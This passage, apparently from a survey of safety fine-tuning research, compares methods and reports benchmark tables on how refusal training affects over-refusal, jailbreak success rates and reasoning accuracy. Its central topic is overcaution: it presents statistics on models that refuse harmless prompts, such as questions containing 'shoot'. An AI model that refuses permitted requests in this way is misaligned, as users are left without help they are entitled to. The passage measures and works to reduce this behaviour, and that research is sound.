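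The paper includes no experiment with next-token loss on the same benign answers. The nearest comparison is STAR-1, a baseline that uses ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of safety reasoning examples. It answered 65.2% of the XSTest prompts, and 10.7% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 1.1% for the method with the KL anchor. The two methods also differ in their safety loss and data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the anchor's form.

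The two losses should differ most when the initial model already refuses too much. Suppose it refuses a harmless prompt 20% of the time, and safety training has raised this to 60%. If the only possible replies are a refusal and a proper answer, the gradient of forward KL with respect to the refusal logit is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the gradient of next-token loss on the proper answer is 0.6. Both losses push the refusal rate down. Once the rate is back at 20%, the KL gradient is zero, but next-token loss still has a gradient of 0.2 and keeps lowering the rate.

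A KL anchor therefore preserves a model's original over-refusal, while next-token loss can correct it. The mixed runs by Gupta and colleagues used the model's own answers to benign prompts, with refusals discarded. Next-token loss on such answers should correct old refusals with little change in style.

### The wording of the refusal

Over-refusal can also change substantially while the benign examples stay the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each safety reply into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the replies to the harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered in two sets of harmless prompts (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

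| Reply to harmful training prompts | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Stock statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 statements, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
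| Reasons only, naming the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Giving reasons without a stock statement reduced over-refusal by 19 to 32 points, and reasons that referred to the specific request reduced it further. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Removing the statement lowered safety on the direct harmful prompts by up to six points, but average safety on four tests with more adversarial prompts stayed about the same.

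The result for "Thank you for asking!" is informative because the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. It appeared before every safety reply, so the model could learn to produce it in response to alarming wording and then continue with reasons for declining. This fits the analysis of first tokens in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. If 256 prompts all train the same opening, their effects add up on any similar prompt. Reasons that begin differently reinforce one another less.

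Kim and Kim tested the link to wording by adding the stock statement only when a training prompt contained a chosen word. Attaching it to "shoot" lowered the share of harmless questions containing that word that the model answered from 88% to 72%, while attaching it to other words left the share at 88% to 90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was attached to "money" but also fell to 42% when it was attached to any of the other words. Each word had only 50 test questions, so one question changes the result by two percentage points.

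The benign prompts still matter, but comparisons of benign data are reliable only if the refusals have the same wording. When a developer has few suitable benign prompts, rewriting the refusals may be the easier way to reduce over-refusal.

### Whether close benign prompts weaken refusal

The similarity that spreads refusal to harmless prompts can also spread compliance to harmful ones. In the invented example, training without an anchor can raise refusal of harmful prompts through three weights, but training with an anchor of alarming but harmless prompts can raise it only through the intent weight. If training moves the weights by the same total distance in each case, refusal of harmful prompts reaches 95% with no anchor, 87% with an anchor of ordinary prompts and 61% with an anchor of alarming but harmless ones. More training can close the gap if the model represents harmful intent separately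 from alarming wording. If it doesn't, training can't raise refusal of harmful prompts without also raising refusal of alarming but harmless ones.

In most of the experiments, attacks succeeded more often after training with added or more closely matched benign prompts. Xue and colleagues measured attack success on SORRY-Bench at 8.0% with the closest benign prompts and about 4% with the looser versions. In reinforcement learning, replacing Alpaca with matched prompts raised it from 8.2% to 25.3%. Gupta and colleagues found that adding benign prompts to the training attacks raised success on WildJailbreak by two to six points. They describe the mixed models as still much safer than the initial ones, but Llama-3-8B was not much safer on WildGuardMix, another set of attacks. There, 3.2% of attacks succeeded before training, and 2.9% and 4.4% succeeded after the two mixed runs.

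Some of the increase in successful attacks when benign prompts are added is less serious than it looks, because a model that refuses almost everything also refuses most attacks. A fair test would adjust training until the models refuse the same number of harmful prompts, then compare how often they refuse harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues aimed for this in their main comparisons, but the studies of benign data did not.

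A small number of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may have little effect either way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added the 250 harmless XSTest prompts to its mixture of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose by five points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed the same in Qwen2.5-7B and fell by two points in Llama-3-8B. The share of harmless OR-Bench prompts answered fell by three points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose by 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and stayed the same in Llama-3-8B.

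The paper found that the same 250 XSTest prompts reduced over-refusal more when they were used before refusal training. An extra stage trained the lower half of each model to move these prompts' activations away from those of 500 harmful prompts, and the usual mixture followed. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% after the usual mixture alone and 53% when the XSTest prompts were part of that mixture. Llama-3-8B answered 85%, compared with 59% for both alternatives. Safety stayed within two points of the usual mixture in these two models and rose by nine points in the smallest model. The extra stage lowered Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%. The stage included a small next-token term to preserve general ability, but its main loss used only alarming-sounding prompts, both harmful and harmless, so ordinary knowledge was weakly anchored.

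## Safety data written by another model and the loss of reasoning

The choice of benign prompts affects over-refusal, but the replies to harmful prompts can also cause side effects. These matter most in models that reason at length before answering. The safety data for such models usually contain both reasoning and refusals, usually written by another model or a person.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the common practice of teaching a model to reason before training it for safety. They took three reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and fine-tuned all their parameters for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, with no benign examples.

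The researchers compared two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning before each refusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the refusal follows several paragraphs of reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

The average accuracy of s1.1-32B on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The Qwen model had scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal more than cancelled the gain from that training. The table gives accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

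| Model and safety data | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, before | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, before | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B, before | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 34.8 | 1.2 |
| SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

After fine-tuning on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, or about two questions. A related model had written SafeChain's text, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data close to a model's own distribution do less damage. The DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, so it may have lost less because it changed less. But LIMO-32B lost eight points without becoming any safer, which makes this second explanation less convincing.

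### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the conjecture by having the model rewrite the safety data before training on it. They gave the model the original reasoning to restate in its own words, then did the same with the final answer. They kept the original if the new version was longer than 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task.

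They fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-7B on three datasets, each in its original form and a rewritten form. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote long reasoning that quotes safety policies. R1-ACT has 859 harmful and 100 benign prompts, with reasoning that states whether the request is harmful. For harmful requests, the reasoning ends with a fixed sentence and the final answer is empty. They measured reasoning as average accuracy on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and safety as the average percentage of safe replies on three sets of harmful prompts.

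| Safety data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 points on DirectRefusal and 21.2 on R1-ACT, or 77% and 58% of the loss. The gain of 3.4 points on STAR-1 is less certain and could come from small details of the procedure. Changing "This is" to "Below is" in one of the rewriting prompts for DirectRefusal moved average reasoning by 2.2 points.

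The larger s1.1-32B showed a similar pattern with DirectRefusal. Its reasoning average, which included a small competition mathematics test in place of MMLU-Pro, fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Rewriting the data made both models somewhat easier to attack. The share of safe replies on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% with the original data to 91.2% with the rewritten data in the 7B model, and from 91.6% to 82.0% in the 32B model.

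Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of DirectRefusal data and the share that the model had rewritten. Increasing the number of original examples from 100 to 600 reduced accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600, rewriting all of the examples instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4% and made the trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems more like the initial model's.

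Both experiments include a condition with 600 original examples, but the result was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Results could therefore vary by more than 12 points between runs. The 37-point gain from full rewriting is still too large to dismiss as noise.

### Length, wording and authorship

Length probably does not explain the gain on DirectRefusal. In the example Xie and colleagues give, the rewritten reasoning, "For safety, I must not answer this question", is about as short as the original. Length and format may explain more of the difference between datasets. Other models or people wrote the original versions of all three datasets, but the model fine-tuned on STAR-1, which has long reasoning, was more than twice as accurate as the one fine-tuned on DirectRefusal.

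Rewriting can also vary the wording. The original DirectRefusal data repeat one sentence 1,000 times, but the model can phrase each rewritten version differently. Kim and Kim found that drawing an opening statement from 15 variants instead of repeating one reduced over-refusal, without changing who wrote the data. Varied wording could also reduce over-refusal here if the model has learned to give its stock refusal to mathematics problems.

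There are signs that refusals explain some of the accuracy lost on MATH-500. Xie and colleagues found that trained models relied heavily on stock phrases in their XSTest replies, and they use this to explain why the models' MATH-500 answers shared so little wording with the initial model's. A refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved the problem. It also lowers similarity to the initial model, so the link between similarity and accuracy doesn't show that the model lost the ability to reason. Counting refusals on MATH-500 would show how much of the loss they explain.

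The tests also partly measure whether a model finishes its answer within the token limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. After training on the original R1-ACT data, it scored 4.3%, well below chance.

Xie and colleagues did not have a second model rewrite the same examples from the same prompts, which would have been a better test of authorship. If the second model's versions had worked equally well, varied wording would be the more likely cause of the improvement.

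The loss of reasoning also depends on how training updates the parameters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on refusal datasets with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning close to its original level. LoRA balanced safety and reasoning best when the matrices it adds had rank one, the lowest possible. Safety data written by another model therefore need not cause a large loss of reasoning.

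Xie and colleagues obtained their best result with a form of LoRA. Training on rewritten DirectRefusal data brought safety to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, slightly above the initial 57.8%. The matching run on original data is not a useful comparison because the model apparently learned nothing, as its safety scores on all three tests are identical to the untrained model's.

### Generating safe reasoning without an outside text

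Rewriting needs an existing set of safe replies, but *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts. It puts an instruction before each harmful prompt ("The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt.") and has a frozen copy of the initial model respond. The copy answers benign prompts without the instruction. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction. The benign examples are an anchor made from the model's own answers.

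The instruction is necessary because the model rarely refuses some harmful prompts without it. Lee and colleagues tried sampling five responses per prompt without the instruction and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time then has a 3% chance of being kept, so the data mostly contain prompts that need no training. This method did not improve the safety of Qwen3-8B.

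The instruction does have a cost in KL terms, because it can change the proportions among safe replies that the nearest safe distribution would keep. Let h be the share of harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that

teacher's KL − ThinkSafe's KL = (1 − h) × G_benign + h × (G_harmful − H)

Each G is the average divergence of a teacher's safe replies from the initial model's own safe replies, with one G for benign prompts and one for harmful prompts. H is the same quantity for the replies that the instruction produces. ThinkSafe therefore has the lower KL unless the instruction distorts the refusals enough to outweigh both of the teacher's terms.

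Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 4% of the time. Two wordings each make up 49.5% of its refusals, and a third makes up 1%. Any target that always refuses has a reverse KL of at least 3.22 nats from the initial model. If the instruction produces only the two common wordings, in a ratio of three to one, the reverse KL is 0.14 nats above this minimum. If a teacher always uses the third wording, it is 4.61 nats above the minimum.

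Lee and colleagues caution that the KL of the training target does not by itself determine performance. The KL, like the projection result, covers only the training prompts, and the model may also fit the target badly.

The table gives results for two of the models, all of which were trained with LoRA. The figures for harmful replies are averages over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and those for reasoning are averages over four tests.

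| Model and safety data | Harmful replies | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 29.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 24.2 | 32.0 | 74.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.5 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| STAR-1 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.8 | 2.8 | 77.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B, before | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
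| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe preserved reasoning in both Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-8B. On R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 left fewer harmful replies than ThinkSafe but lowered the reasoning score by three points and caused more over-refusal. DirectRefusal barely affected reasoning in Qwen3-4B and lowered R1-Distill-8B's score by less than five points, whereas s1.1-7B lost 39 points under full fine-tuning. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, but it is consistent with the finding that LoRA avoids most of the reasoning loss from safety fine-tuning.

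These datasets differ in size, prompts and format as well as authorship, so swapping data between two small models is a cleaner test. Lee and colleagues generated ThinkSafe data with Qwen3-1.7B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen lost 22.6 points, which would leave it at about 42%, below the 53.8% that the DeepSeek model scored before training. The DeepSeek model got worse even though Qwen, which wrote its data, was the better reasoner. The teacher's weakness therefore can't fully explain either loss. A larger pair of models showed the same pattern.

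This is the best evidence that authorship matters, because the same procedure produced both datasets. The exchange replaced both the benign answers and the refusals, so the evidence applies to both. Exchanging only the refusals would show whether the safety data alone cause the loss.

Even safety data that a model wrote itself can cause a large loss of reasoning accuracy if its format differs from the model's usual one. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the benign answers, so each model still trained on its own text. Reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.6% to 64.1% for R1-Distill-8B. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt the model's reasoning habits.

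Lee and colleagues also measured how predictable the safety data were to the model before safety fine-tuning. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1. This gap overstates the difference in KL, because perplexity depends on how varied the text is as well as its distance from the model, and ThinkSafe samples at a temperature of 0.6, which favours common wording.

### Reinforcement learning with a reasoning anchor

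*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, so the model writes most of its own training responses. Training starts with a short warm-up on 100 harmful prompts, with reasoning and refusals written by a stronger model. GRPO then uses four rewards for harmful prompts: recognising in the reasoning that the prompt is dangerous, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. GPT-4o grades all four. The same batches include mathematics and programming problems, which a program can grade.

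At each step, the method compares the gradient g_s of the safety loss with the gradient g_r of the reasoning loss. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would harm reasoning, so the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). Sun and colleagues prove that, to first order, the corrected update does not reduce performance on the reasoning objective. Like the null-space method of Niu and colleagues, the correction protects only what the reasoning data cover.

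The choice of reasoning data makes the protection even narrower. The method selects problems from a candidate pool, keeping those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety update, but it excludes from the anchor the problems on which the update would reduce performance most.

Reasoning nevertheless changed little on average. The table gives results for three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. General ability is the average over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU. Safety is the average over tests that grade the reasoning as well as the answer.

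| Model | General ability, before | General ability, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten of the 166 programming problems that is not visible in the average. Scores on two tests of professional work fell by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

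Most of the protection seems to come from reinforcement learning itself. Without any reasoning data, the 7B model still scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% before training and 93.1% with the full method. Adding the data back without the gradient correction also gave 90.6%. Supervised training on DirectRefusal cut s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%. The models and data differ, but a gap this large is consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning.

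The 7B model's average refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7% across three over-refusal tests. Adding benign prompts to the training reduced this to 22.3% but also lowered average safety on two tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. The reasoning scores appear to come from the version trained without benign prompts, because that version's safety scores match those in the main results. Sun and colleagues do not report reasoning scores for the version that refuses less.

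### Comparing the remedies

Lee et al. and Sun et al. both trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives percentages before and after training, and includes s1.1-7B trained on rewritten DirectRefusal data for reference. Each reasoning average covers different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

| Method | Reasoning | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
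|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, full fine-tuning | 57.8 → 48.7 | 51.2 → 8.8 | Not reported |
| ThinkSafe | 69.2 → 69.6 | 53.2 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| SAVeR², no benign prompts | 65.5 → 64.8 | 46.8 → 1.6 | 3 → 42 |
| SAVeR² with benign prompts | Not reported | 46.8 → 4.4 | 3 → 10 |

ThinkSafe preserved both reasoning and willingness to answer on this model, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. SAVeR² stopped nearly all of them but caused more over-refusal. ThinkSafe was much more effective on Qwen3-4B, where harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 43.0% to 7.5%, so its weak result here may be due more to the model than to the method. Lee and colleagues note that ThinkSafe depends on safety knowledge the model already has.

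The main gap in the evidence on rewriting is its effect on over-refusal. The model s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless XSTest prompts before training on the original DirectRefusal data and only half of them afterward. Xie and colleagues don't give a figure for the rewritten version.

Rewriting probably takes the least compute of the three, since the model only has to rewrite about 1,000 examples before ordinary fine-tuning. ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours on Qwen3-0.6B, including data generation, while GRPO with a safety reward took 21.3 hours and preserved slightly more reasoning (45.7% against 44.0%). Replacing next-token loss with forward KL on ThinkSafe's benign answers raised its reasoning score to 45.5% and its total time to 3.45 hours. SAVeR² has no comparable timing, but it needs fresh responses and GPT-4o grades throughout training.

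Lee and colleagues suggest that self-generated safety data could also be the starting point for reinforcement learning. Using such data in SAVeR² instead of the 100 warm-up examples from a stronger model would show whether even this small amount of outside text affects reasoning.
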